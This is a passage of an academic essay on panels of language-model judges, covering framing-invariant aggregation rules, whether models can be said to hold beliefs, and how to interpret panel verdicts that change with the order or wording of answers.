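The same thing could happen to a panel that checks software. Suppose a developer asks three judges whether an AI agent is safe before and after an update. Judge 1 thinks both versions are safe, Judge 2 thinks only the old one is, and Judge 3 thinks only the new one is. If the developer asks whether each version is safe, majorities say yes to both, and the new version passes. If the developer asks whether the old version is safe and whether the update made a safe agent unsafe or an unsafe one safe, majorities again say yes to both. Those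 answers imply that the new version is unsafe, so it fails. Both pairs of questions are natural ways to review an update.

### Rules that ignore the choice of basic questions

Cariani and colleagues asked which aggregation rules are immune to this problem. With $k$ basic yes-or-no propositions there are $2^k$ complete positions, one for each combination of answers. Choosing other basic propositions amounts to relabelling these positions, so a translation $\tau$ is a one-to-one reassignment of positions to positions. A rule $A$ that turns the positions $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of $n$ members into one for the group is *translation invariant* if, for every translation,

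$$A\big(\tau(v_1), \dots, \tau(v_n)\big) = \tau\big(A(v_1, \dots, v_n)\big)$$

It then makes no difference whether the group translates its members' views and combines them, or combines them first and translates the result.

Very few rules are translation-invariant. If there are at least $\log_2(n+2)$ basic propositions, such a rule must always adopt the whole position of some member, and which member it adopts can depend only on who agrees with whom, not on the content of the positions.

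Suppose the rule returns a position $w$ that no member holds. The members hold at most $n$ positions, and the bound guarantees at least $n+2$, so there is another position $x$ that nobody holds. Take the translation that swaps $w$ and $x$ and leaves every other position unchanged. It does not affect any member's view, so the rule receives the same input and must return $w$ again. But invariance requires the output to be translated along with the input, which would make it $x$. This is a contradiction, so the rule must return a position that some member holds.

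The rule's choice of which member to follow can depend only on the pattern of agreement among the members. If two sets of votes have the same pattern, say with members 1 and 2 agreeing and everybody else holding different views, then some translation turns the first set into the second. By invariance, if the rule adopts member 3's position in the first case, it must adopt member 3's position in the second.

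The bound is exact. The committee on Bonn and Berlin falls just below it, since two propositions allow only four positions and the bound requires five for three members. In this case, a strange rule is possible that picks the position nobody holds whenever there is exactly one such position. The rule is translation invariant, but it would leave both institutions in Bonn, the only outcome that no member wanted.

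Dietrich reached a similar conclusion from a different requirement. He required that changing the agenda never reverse a collective judgment that all members support, including judgments that their answers only imply. A rule that meets this requirement and adopts any set of judgments that all members share must always adopt the complete judgments of one member, though not always the same one.

### What invariance costs

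The most natural invariant rule is plurality voting on complete positions. The panel adopts the position that the most members hold, and if positions tie, it adopts the one whose supporter comes first on a fixed list of members. Like every invariant rule above the bound, this one does not treat members equally. If all the members disagree, the rule has to adopt someone's position, say member 1's. If members 1 and 2 then exchange positions, the pattern of agreement is the same, so the rule still follows member 1 and the outcome changes. Under a rule that treated members equally, the outcome would stay the same.

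This is a serious objection in a democracy, because citizens have a claim to equal influence. It is less serious for a panel of models, because an operator may have good reason to let the most accurate judge break ties, and doing so doesn't obviously wrong the other judges. But if the order of the judges is arbitrary, the verdict depends on that order instead of on the choice of questions.

Cariani and colleagues also show that every invariant rule above the bound is either a dictatorship, which always follows the same member, or open to manipulation. For example, under plurality voting with the votes in the table above, a tie-break in favour of member 1 moves both institutions. Member 2, who opposes moving both, could pretend to share member 3's view, and then only the government would move. Models that judge in isolation are poorly placed to vote strategically, but someone who controlled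 one of them might do so. People can also manipulate rules that are not invariant, by influencing which questions are treated as basic.

Plurality voting also ignores partial agreement. Suppose nine judges rate an answer yes (1) or no (0) on four criteria. Seven of them hold the positions 1111, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110, 0011 and 1100, one each, and the other two hold 0000. On each criterion, five of the nine judges say yes, but plurality voting returns 0000 because it is the only position that two judges share. Nehring and colleagues argue that a rule that can overrule a consistent majority view like this should not count as majoritarian.

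Framing can also affect the verdict when a panel chooses the position closest to the judges' views overall, because closeness depends on which questions are treated as basic. If the basic questions are whether the parliament moves and whether the government moves, "both move" and "neither moves" differ on two answers. If they are whether the parliament moves and whether the two institutions share a city, the same positions differ on only one. Cariani and colleagues prove that the only invariant measure of distance treats any two different positions as equally far apart.

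They conclude that the real source of the trouble is the requirement, also part of robust group rationality, that the group always take a complete position. Without it, the panel can return all the positions that tie for the most support and needs no tie-break. This rule is translation invariant and treats all members alike. In the Bonn example, it returns all three members' positions. The committee therefore decides that at least one institution moves, since all three positions agree on that, but not which ones. Whether leaving a question open in this way could itself express what a panel thinks is a separate matter.

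### Where the results apply

Nine judges who rate an answer on four independent yes-or-no criteria meet the theorem's bound, because four criteria allow 16 positions and the theorem requires at least 11. Three judges need only three criteria to meet it. Many panels that work from a rubric therefore meet this bound.

When an odd number of consistent members vote on a single yes-or-no question, the majority verdict does not depend on framing. The only translation between framings that changes anything swaps yes and no, and if every member's answer swaps, so does the majority's. Majority voting is therefore translation invariant here, and it also treats members equally. Nehring and colleagues cite a related result from 1952, in which Kenneth May showed that majority voting is the only rule for two options that treats the voters alike, treats the options alike and responds positively to added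 support.

If a panel's verdict on a single question flips with the framing, at least one member's answer must therefore have flipped too, as in the opening example. The exception is a panel with an even number of members whose operator counts a tie as "no". If four consistent judges split two against two, such a panel answers "no" to both "Is X better than Y?" and "Is X no better than Y?".

Full translation invariance is also more than most operators would require, because it covers every possible set of basic propositions, including contrived ones such as "the answer is either both accurate and clear or neither". Cariani and colleagues accept that invariance is not always desirable, but think it matters when a group has no way to settle on one set of questions. An operator with a good rubric often can settle on one. If accuracy and clarity are what users care about, and judges can assess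 each on its own evidence, that is some reason to treat them as basic. It is harder to choose between the two ways of reviewing an updated agent.

An operator who cares about only one verdict can more simply ask for it directly and count the votes. In the Bonn example, the conclusion-based procedure rejects moving both institutions whichever questions count as basic. The three judges likewise reject $q$ by two votes to one, whatever else the operator asks them. But the panel then has no explanation of its verdict that a majority supports. Most of its members think X's calculation is correct, and most think that this would make X the better answer, yet the panel votes against saying that X is better. If the operator wants the panel's reasons to support its conclusion, as one would expect of someone who had made up their mind, the operator has to overrule the majority on at least one question,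 and the presentation can determine which.

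## Can beliefs be ascribed to models whose answers shift with framing?

The results on voting rules assume that each member has a consistent view. Many language models don't obviously meet that assumption, because their answers change with order or wording. If such models have no beliefs, a panel of them can only combine their outputs. If they do have beliefs, the method used to identify them might also show whether the panel has beliefs of its own.

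### What the standards say about wording

One approach looks inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when some pattern in a model's internal activity deserves to count as belief-like. They give four requirements:

- **Accuracy:** the pattern tracks the truth on settled questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it treats logically related sentences consistently, and rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning makes no difference to it.
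- **Uniformity:** it works the same way across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when working out what to say.

All four come in degrees. Coherence sounds like framing invariance, but it applies to the model's internal representations, not its answers. A model might represent "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" in the same way, yet answer questions about them differently because something else also affects its output. On this standard, a change in answer under a new framing is at most indirect evidence that the model lacks a belief.

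Finding the pattern is difficult. Researchers usually train a *probe*, a small separate model that uses the larger model's internal activity to predict whether a sentence is true. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a published probing method that was over 80% accurate on common facts. Its accuracy fell to 40–60% on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe had apparently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth itself.

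Interpretivists (often called interpretationists in this literature) look at behaviour instead. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman ask whether supposing that a system is rational and has certain beliefs and desires predicts its actions well enough. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) roughly takes "well enough" to mean that the explanation is sufficiently simpler than the alternatives and makes sufficiently accurate predictions across a wide range of possible circumstances.

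An explanation of a judge's answers should also cover cases where the question is reworded or the options are reordered. An explanation that predicts when the order will change the answer is therefore better than one that works for only one order, even though it requires adding a bias to the initial assumption that the judge is a rational agent.

The two approaches can disagree. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that a model's internal states could represent the world even though its behaviour is too disorganised for it to have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in models, because models do little except produce text and have no clear reason to care about winning a bet.

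### One hidden number per case

Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned the interpretationist idea into a measurement in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. If a model believes something, its degree of belief should affect everything it reports and decides about it. An observer who sees some of the model's answers should then be able to infer that degree of belief and predict the others.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and considered whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social-science experiment and considered whether the average outcome was higher under condition A than condition B.

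Nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, answered 16 prompts about each case. Three prompts asked how likely the thing was, as a number, on a five-point verbal scale or as a choice between five ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these decisions formed matched sets, shown here for kidney disease:

| Probability threshold | Bet | Cost of errors |
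|---|---|---|
| Screen if disease is at least 33.3% likely | Win 2 points if the patient is ill, otherwise lose 1 | Missing a case is 2 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |
| At least 20% | Win 4 or lose 1 | 4 times as bad |
| At least 10% | Win 9 or lose 1 | 9 times as bad |
| At least 5% | Win 19 or lose 1 | 19 times as bad |

The three prompts in each row call for the same decision from anyone who simply maximises expected points or minimises expected costs. If $z$ is the probability that the patient is ill, a bet that wins $r$ points or loses 1 is worth taking when

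$$rz > 1 - z, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad z > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

Comparing expected losses gives the same inequality, because the expected loss is $rz$ from failing to screen and $1-z$ from screening.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a model's answers about a case all depend on one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, its degree of belief. For a yes-or-no prompt $j$, where $a_j = 1$ means "yes", they assumed that

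$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The log-odds of a "yes" increase linearly with the log-odds of the belief. The slope $\beta_j$ sets how sharply the answer responds to the belief, and $\alpha_j$ sets how readily the model says "yes" to that prompt regardless of the case. A further assumption, that the probability a model reports equals $z$ on average, gives $z$ a meaningful scale.

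These assumptions are restrictive. Each prompt has the same $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ in all the cases of a domain, and each case has the same $z$ for all 16 prompts. If every answer could have its own adjustment, the equation would fit any behaviour.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the settings for each prompt on one group of cases, then tested them on new cases. They inferred $z$ from the three likelihood reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions to predict the reports. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and $z$ accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

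For the best models, the equation's predictions also remained accurate when it was fitted to two of the three framings in two of the domains and tested on the third framing in the third domain. Adding a second hidden number for each case made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against a fragmented model that uses one belief when it bets and another when it weighs errors, because a second number should then have improved the predictions.

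### How a framing effect can leave the belief alone

The equation implies a *decision threshold* for each prompt, which is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say "yes" or "no". Setting the right-hand side to zero gives

$$z^* = \text{logit}^{-1}\!\left(-\frac{\alpha_j}{\beta_j}\right)$$

A model that followed its instructions exactly would have a threshold of 33.3% for all three prompts in the table's first row. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models had different thresholds for equivalent prompts, and often needed a higher probability before accepting a bet. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

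Suppose a weaker model has $\beta = 2$ for both a threshold prompt and the equivalent bet, but $\alpha$ is 1.39 for the prompt and 0 for the bet. Its decision threshold is then 33.3% for the prompt and 50% for the bet.

| Model's belief that the patient is ill | Chance it says "screen" | Chance it takes the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 40% | 64% | 31% |
| 80% | 98% | 94% |

For the patient at 40%, the model's most likely answer changes from "yes" to "no", although its belief is the same. Someone who knew the two values of $\alpha$ could have predicted the change. Under both framings, the model is also more likely to say "yes" for a patient to whom it assigns a higher probability of illness. The model can therefore hold the same beliefs under both framings even when the framing systematically shifts its answers. If the effect were erratic, pushing the answer in a different direction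 for each patient, an observer could not infer any belief from the answers.

Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models can have degrees of belief, but perhaps not as probabilities that the models then compare with a stated rule. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether the shifts are irrational. An agent that dislikes risk might reasonably demand better odds before betting.

The same method could apply to judges that compare two answers. The hidden number would be the judge's degree of belief that X is better, and a preference for the first slot would raise $\alpha$ when X comes first and lower it when Y does. This bias is like the unequal balance discussed earlier, but testing hundreds of pairs instead of one can show whether the bias is constant. A judge that picked the first answer regardless of content would have a slope near zero, so the method could distinguish a biased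 judge from one with no view.

Smolin and Wilder's kidney-disease prompts always put screening or accepting the bet first, so a constant bias towards the first option would have raised $\alpha$ without being noticed. Their evidence concerns different descriptions of a decision, and the effect of option order would need a separate test.

They also confine their conclusions to one-off decisions about a single unknown with two possible values. Within those limits, they claim that belief is a useful concept for predicting what capable models do. They accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models believe anything. The hidden number also doesn't have to correspond to a pattern inside the model of the kind Herrmann and Levinstein want.

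### Probabilities that do not add up

Other recent studies seem to support the opposite conclusion. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro how likely it was that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, and it answered 3%. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures", which describes the same event, and it answered 10%.

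Three models were tested on ten forecasting scenarios for each of three rules. The rules were that two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and that a narrower event should never get a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the models' answers broke the rules more than half the time in almost every combination of model and rule. When related questions were asked in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

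Other studies have found similar results. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had already found that models depart from the rules of probability in ways that resemble human errors. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that the probabilities models gave after seeing evidence did not consistently match those that followed from the models' own earlier answers. However, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* reports that larger and more capable models update more coherently.

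Filbry and colleagues disagree with Smolin and Wilder partly because their tests measured consistency differently. Filbry and colleagues counted any mismatch as a violation, however small, so a model whose answer varied by one point between conversations would fail even if the wording stayed the same. Smolin and Wilder allowed for noise and tested whether answers were consistent across hundreds of cases. A model that gives the same conflict a 3% chance and then a 10% chance still treats it as far less likely than something it gives an 80% chance.

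*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found usable beliefs and incoherent probabilities in the same models. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout each estimated the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate context, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. If the reported probability contains everything the model knows that bears on the decision, someone who has the report should learn nothing more from the decision about whether the patient has the condition. The researchers call this *sufficiency*.

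Every model failed the main statistical test of sufficiency on all four medical tasks, which means the models were acting on information that their reports left out. But the amount left out was often small. Adding a model's decision to its report reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama.

The probabilities the models reported were much less consistent. A patient's overall risk should equal the average of the risks given each possible value of some further fact, weighted by how likely each value is. The models generally departed from this rule by far more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. So a model's reported probabilities can be a good guide to what it will do even when they break the rules of probability.

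Incoherence limits how precise a belief anyone can ascribe to a model. Answers of 3% under one framing and 10% under another support the claim that the model thinks 1,000 deaths unlikely, but not that it thinks them less than 5% likely. If an operator's policy were to act at 5%, the wording of the question would determine whether the operator acted. Similarly, when a model judges two closely matched answers, its belief may be too imprecise to favour either one.

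### Stability as well as strength

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that an operator could avoid these problems by trusting only the claims a model supports strongly. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile, because taking "Oslo is in Sweden" as given would undermine it.

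To measure this, they take a claim $P$ that the model believes and the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all the claims in the same domain that the model doesn't reject. The *graded stability* of $P$ is the share of the others that leave its probability above the model's threshold for belief, $t$:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\big|\{x \in \mathcal{X} \setminus \{P\} : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}\big|}{\big|\mathcal{X} \setminus \{P\}\big|}$$

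They estimated these probabilities with probes in 12 models, using claims about city locations, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. A claim's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability, with median $R^2$ between 0.39 and 0.47 in the three domains. Exact coherence was again very rare, but making the probabilities coherent typically required adjusting them by only about 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

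Stability in this sense concerns other claims, not rewordings of the same one, so a stable belief could still produce answers that change with framing. The measure is somewhat related to behaviour. When the researchers matched claims that a model supported equally strongly and then challenged the model's answers three times, its support for the less stable claims moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain. The individual estimates were imprecise, and only 11 were clearly above zero. Stability is also not good in itself, since a model that maintained an error whatever the evidence would score highly.

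The finding most relevant to panels is that the same claims tended to be unusually fragile across models, even after the researchers controlled for how strongly each model supported them. The correlations were modest, with medians of 0.23 to 0.31, and the shared test sentences and probing method may explain some of them. But they fit the evidence that judges tend to flip on the same items, so a panel could agree almost unanimously on a claim even if all its members would waver on it.

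### Which entity has the belief?

A model usually reasons in writing before it answers, and its reasoning can differ from run to run. Smolin and Wilder used this variation to ask whether a belief belongs to the model (the trained system that every user shares) or to an *instance* (that system together with the text of one conversation).

Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 were each given 30 cases from each domain. For each case, the model wrote five lines of reasoning, then gave five independent probability estimates from each. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation among the estimates for a case. Answers generally predicted others from the same line of reasoning better than those from a different line, though they usually predicted the latter better than chance too. The result covers only these two models, but it suggests that instances of a model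 share much of what they believe and form the rest as they reason.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a believer must be able to revise a belief in response to strong evidence against it. A deployed model's parameters no longer change, so it cannot revise anything permanently, but it can take account of evidence within a conversation. It might therefore have beliefs that are active for a while but no standing ones. On this view, an instance might hold a judgment, but only for the length of a conversation.

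The question is harder for a panel. When an operator swaps X and Y, three new instances read the second prompt without having seen the first. If beliefs belong to models, one panel has given two verdicts. If they belong to instances, two panels with the same models and the same rule have given one verdict each, and a flip is more like two juries disagreeing than one jury changing its mind. In that case, the flip is weaker evidence about whether either panel had a view, but the operator can no longer treat either verdict as what "the panel" thinks.

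### Testing a panel for a belief of its own

Smolin and Wilder tested models one at a time, as did Filbry, Yamin, Dies and their colleagues. The hidden-number test would need few changes to work on a panel. An operator could give every member a range of matched prompts about several hundred pairs of answers, present each pair in both orders, and combine the votes with the same rule each time. An analyst would then ignore the individual votes, infer one number for each pair from some of the collective verdicts, and try to predict the others. If the numbers predicted verdicts under framings the analyst had held back, an interpretationist would have some reason to say that the panel believes one answer is better to that degree.

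It would be weak evidence for a belief beyond those of the members, because a panel that merely votes can pass. Suppose three models follow instructions exactly and believe that X is better to degrees 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Asked whether the probability is at least $\tau$, the majority follows the median, as it does for scores on a single scale:

$$\text{verdict is “yes”} \iff \text{median}(z_1, z_2, z_3) \geq \tau$$

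The panel behaves like a single judge with a belief of 0.3, which is the middle member's belief. The members' average is 0.47, so at a threshold of 33.3% a judge with the average belief would answer "yes", while the panel answers "no". An analyst might mistake this difference for evidence that the panel has judgments of its own.

The comparison should therefore be with everything the members believe and how the rule combines it. If member $k$ votes "yes" to a prompt with probability $p_k$, and the three vote independently, the chance of a "yes" majority is

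$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3$$

The analyst can estimate each $p_k$ from that member's own hidden number and biases. If the panel only votes, ascribing a collective belief to it adds nothing to a prediction based on these estimates. A single number may still be a convenient summary of the members' three numbers, but that makes it an aggregate attitude in List's sense.

A panel can also fail the test when all its members pass. Suppose Model 2 dislikes bets and treats a belief of 0.4 as if it were 0.1 whenever a prompt offers one, while the other two models have no such bias. The panel's verdicts then follow the median of whatever the three models act on:

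| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1's belief | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Model 2's belief (in bets, acts as if) | 0.4 (0.1) | 0.4 (0.1) | 0.4 (0.1) |
| Model 3's belief | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Panel acts as if, threshold prompts | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Panel acts as if, bets | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Model 2's bias is the same every time, so an analyst could correct for it. The panel's shift depends on the other members' positions. It is large for the first pair, smaller for the second and absent for the third, so no single correction for bets would fit the panel. One hidden number would also predict the panel's verdicts less accurately than it predicts any member's.

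An analyst has a better chance of finding something collective in a panel that deliberates. The analyst could save the transcript of a discussion, have fresh copies of the members read it, and then give them each prompt, much as Smolin and Wilder restarted models from a saved line of reasoning. If verdicts given after the same transcript predict each other better than they predict verdicts given after a different transcript about the same pair, the discussion has settled something that later verdicts depend on.

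The panel's settled view might still be only its members' separate opinions. The analyst could test this using Yamin and colleagues' idea of sufficiency. After the discussion, fresh copies of each member would report privately how likely X is to be better. If the members' beliefs fully explain the panel's verdicts, then its other verdicts should not help predict its next one once the analyst knows those reports and the members' biases. If the other verdicts do help, the members may be following an agreed position that differs from what they privately think, as in Gilbert's account of joint acceptance.

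Imperfect measurement of the private beliefs could produce the same result. A useful control would be a panel of the same models that voted without discussion. The members' beliefs and biases should fully explain that panel's votes, so anything left unexplained must come from measurement error or a bad fit. Only a clearly larger unexplained remainder in the deliberating panel would count in favour of a group-level belief.

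## What does a panel judge when its verdicts differ across framings?

Those tests require hundreds of pairs, but an operator often has only a few verdicts on one pair and must decide what to report. Suppose nine models compare answers X and Y in both orders and in two wordings that meet the rules for equivalence given earlier. The panel then compares a second pair, also labelled X and Y. Each vote is the model's most common answer over repeated runs, so random variation doesn't explain the differences. X receives these votes:

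| | Wording 1, X first | Wording 1, Y first | Wording 2, X first | Wording 2, Y first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split pair | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 20 of 36 |
| Steady pair | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 32 of 36 |

In the split pair, X wins when it comes first and loses when it comes second. At least four members changed their votes, and all nine may have. In the steady pair, X wins every time, although between two and four members voted for Y at least once.

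There are five main ways to read these results, and each lets a user say something different in the panel's name:

| Reading | Split pair | Steady pair |
|---|---|---|
| No judgment | "The panel returned X twice and Y twice." | "The panel returned X four times and may judge it better." |
| A separate judgment under each presentation | "The panel judges X better when X comes first, and Y better when Y does." | "The panel judges X better under each of these four presentations." |
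| Suspended judgment | "The panel is undecided." | "The panel judges X better." |
| Average support | "The panel supports X to degree 0.56." | "The panel supports X to degree 0.89." |
| Judgment only where all presentations agree | "There is no fact about which answer the panel judges better." | "The panel judges X better." |

### No judgment, or several

If the panel has no judgment on the split pair, we can't use its judgment to predict its next verdict, but we can still use the members' voting records and the order of the answers. Based on those, X will probably win if it comes first. The main objection to saying the panel has no judgment is that this treats the split pair like a question the panel has never seen. The panel's nine models have read both answers several times, so its position seems different from that of a panel that has never been asked.

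On the second reading, the panel has four judgments about each pair. This predicts that each presentation will produce the same verdict if the operator repeats it, but nothing about a third wording. That is a weakness even for the steady pair, because if the panel chose X again under a new wording, most people would take this as a sign that it had favoured X all along, but on this reading it would be a coincidence. For the split pair, the four judgments contradict one another, unless they are about different propositions. As with fragmented beliefs in people, there is little reason to posit a separate judgment that explains only one vote.

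### Undecided, or just unstable?

A panel that splits this way has not necessarily suspended judgment. Friedman (2013) argues in *Suspended Judgment* that suspending judgment takes more than lacking a belief either way. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgment about it. Considering the question isn't enough either. In another of Friedman's examples, a man starts to wonder whether a woman was a juror in a bank robbery trial in 1970, but then a plumber arrives and he forgets about it. He has no belief about the answer, but he isn't agnostic. Friedman concludes that suspension requires an attitude that represents one's indecision. McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, likewise distinguishes neutrality from the mere absence of an attitude, since even rocks neither believe nor disbelieve anything.

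By this standard, the split votes do not count as suspended judgment. Every member picked a winner each time, as did the majority rule, and nothing in the panel represented the question as open. Guilielmo's *Suspended Judgement Rebooted* defends a less demanding view, on which a person suspends judgment when examining a question leaves them unable to judge it. This view requires no commitment to neutrality, so it may suit a panel better. But the panel easily reached a verdict under each presentation. The difficulty appears only when someone compares the verdicts, which the panel does not do.

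A panel that had suspended judgment should choose "undecided" under all four presentations if the operator offered that option. Its forced choices cannot show whether it would. *BayesJudge* includes a proof of this. Let $q$ be the share of forced choices that go to X, and let $u$ be the share of votes that would be ties if the judges could say so. The votes would then divide as follows:

$$\pi_{\text{tie}} = u, \qquad \pi_X = (1-u)\,q, \qquad \pi_Y = (1-u)(1-q)$$

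Every value of $u$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1 fits the same forced choices. For the split pair, where $q$ is 0.56, there could have been no ties, or 80% ties with 11% for X and 9% for Y. The steady pair's 32 votes for X are also compatible with 80% ties, 18% for X and 2% for Y, so a panel can be perfectly stable under forced choice and still judge the answers nearly equal.

If the operator offers a third option, it matters whether that option is "equal" or "undecided". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), slightly improving one of the two alternatives can show which state a person is in, because the improvement breaks a tie but may not resolve indecision.

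An operator could try this on the split pair by correcting a spelling mistake in X. If the panel had regarded the answers as exactly equal, the corrected X should win under all four presentations. It would need two more votes in one of the presentations where Y comes first and one more in the other. If it still lost in either, "tie" would have been the wrong description of the panel's view.

Some evidence suggests that neutrality and instability also differ in practice. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, pairs that a judge called equal in both orders were more alike in wording and content (average similarity 0.893) than pairs on which it picked a winner both times (0.865). The difference is modest, but flipped pairs were hardly more alike than the rest, so a stable "equal" seems to depend more on the texts than a flip does. An operator who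 reports every flip as indecision would hide this distinction.

### Average support

Across the four presentations, X averages 5 out of 9 votes on the split pair and 8 out of 9 on the steady one. We can also use each average to predict how many votes X will get under another presentation of the same kind. For the steady pair, the prediction is never off by more than one vote. For the split pair it is misleading, because five votes would make X the winner, yet X lost twice and never received exactly five.

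The main objection is that the average depends on which presentations the operator includes. If the operator leaves out the first presentation of the split pair, X gets only 13 of the remaining 27 votes and Y takes the lead. On the steady pair, X gets at least 23 of 27 votes whichever presentation the operator leaves out.

A share of votes is also not a degree of belief, unlike the hidden number that Smolin and Wilder inferred from each model's answers. If all nine members thought X was 51% likely to be better and voted accordingly, X would get every vote.

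Reporting a range would preserve more information. Some philosophers represent a person's uncertain opinion with a set of probabilities instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this set to a committee whose members' opinions together represent the person's. Similarly, an operator could report that support for X runs from 33% to 78% on the split pair and from 78% to 100% on the steady one. Only the split pair's range includes 50%, so the winner depends on the presentation only for that pair.

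### Agreement across presentations

The last reading borrows from *supervaluationism*, a theory of vague words such as "tall". There are many acceptable ways to make "tall" precise, each with its own cut-off. On this theory, a sentence is true if it is true under all of them, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mr. Stoop is a borderline case, so "Mr. Stoop is tall" is neither true nor false. But "either Mr. Stoop is tall or he is not" is true, because it holds wherever we put the cut-off.

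For a panel, the equivalent presentations replace the cut-offs. "The panel judges X better" is then true of the steady pair and neither true nor false of the split pair. A user can expect X to win the steady pair under the next equivalent presentation, but can expect only that one of the two answers will win the split pair. The user can still report any verdict that holds under every presentation. If a third answer, Z, lost to both X and Y every time, the panel judges Z the worst of the three, even though it has no determinate view on which of X and Y is better. This partial ranking resembles the incomplete collective judgments that avoided the framing problem in the Bonn example.

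However, the theory also makes "the panel judges X better or it judges Y better" true of the split pair, since one of them wins under each framing. This sounds as if the panel favors one of them and we just don't know which. Critics of supervaluationism make the same complaint about its treatment of vague words. A supervaluationist has to accept that there is a day on which someone stops being a child, while also saying that there is no sharp threshold.

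A more serious objection is that presentations may not be like cut-offs. Every acceptable cut-off for "tall" is a legitimate way to use the word, but a presentation may distort the panel's view, so a single confusing wording could prevent a real judgment from counting. Even so, this reading has an advantage over averaging. Under it, someone speaking for the panel can say "the panel judges X better" only where the operator could not have obtained the opposite verdict by switching to another of the presentations.

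### Polling every order

Many researchers make judging in different orders part of the procedure. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, uses the common rule of running both orders and recording a tie when the winners differ. An unstable judge produces many ties under this rule. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three models gave inconsistent answers to between 25.3% and 76.2% of pairs when the order changed, so at least three-quarters of the least stable model's results would be ties.

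The enlarged procedure gives the same result whichever order the operator starts with, because it always uses every order. But the result now depends on how the operator combines the verdicts. If the operator pools the votes on the split pair, X wins by 20 to 16, but if each presentation's verdict counts once, the result is a 2–2 tie.

Polling every order also takes many more queries as the number of candidates grows. Two candidates have two orders, but four have 24 and six have 720. Operators therefore often use rotations, which put each candidate in each position once. In *Rotation Is Not Enough*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) show that rotations can miss some order effects entirely.

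The rotations of three answers are ABC, BCA and CAB. Read as a circle, each has B after A, C after B and A after C. The other three orders, CBA, BAC and ACB, run in the opposite direction. Suppose a judge gives A 70% support in each of the first three orders and 30% in each of the others. Its average support for A across all six orders is 50%, but an operator who used only the first three would find 70% every time and conclude that the judge was perfectly stable.

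Yuan and Yuan recommend sets of orders that include the reverse of each order and in which each pair of candidates is adjacent equally often. For an even number of candidates, this takes no more runs than rotation. On exam questions with six options, it reduced flips by 4.3–7.8 percentage points compared with rotation in all seven models they tested.

A judge that flips less often is not necessarily more accurate. When Llama 3.1 judged sets of four answers, the new orders cut its flip rate on order-sensitive items from 23.5% to 19.7%, but its accuracy hardly changed. The researchers explain that averaging over orders combines a model's preferences without correcting them. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* likewise found that varying the order of the options improved agreement with humans only when the judge was already strongly biased.

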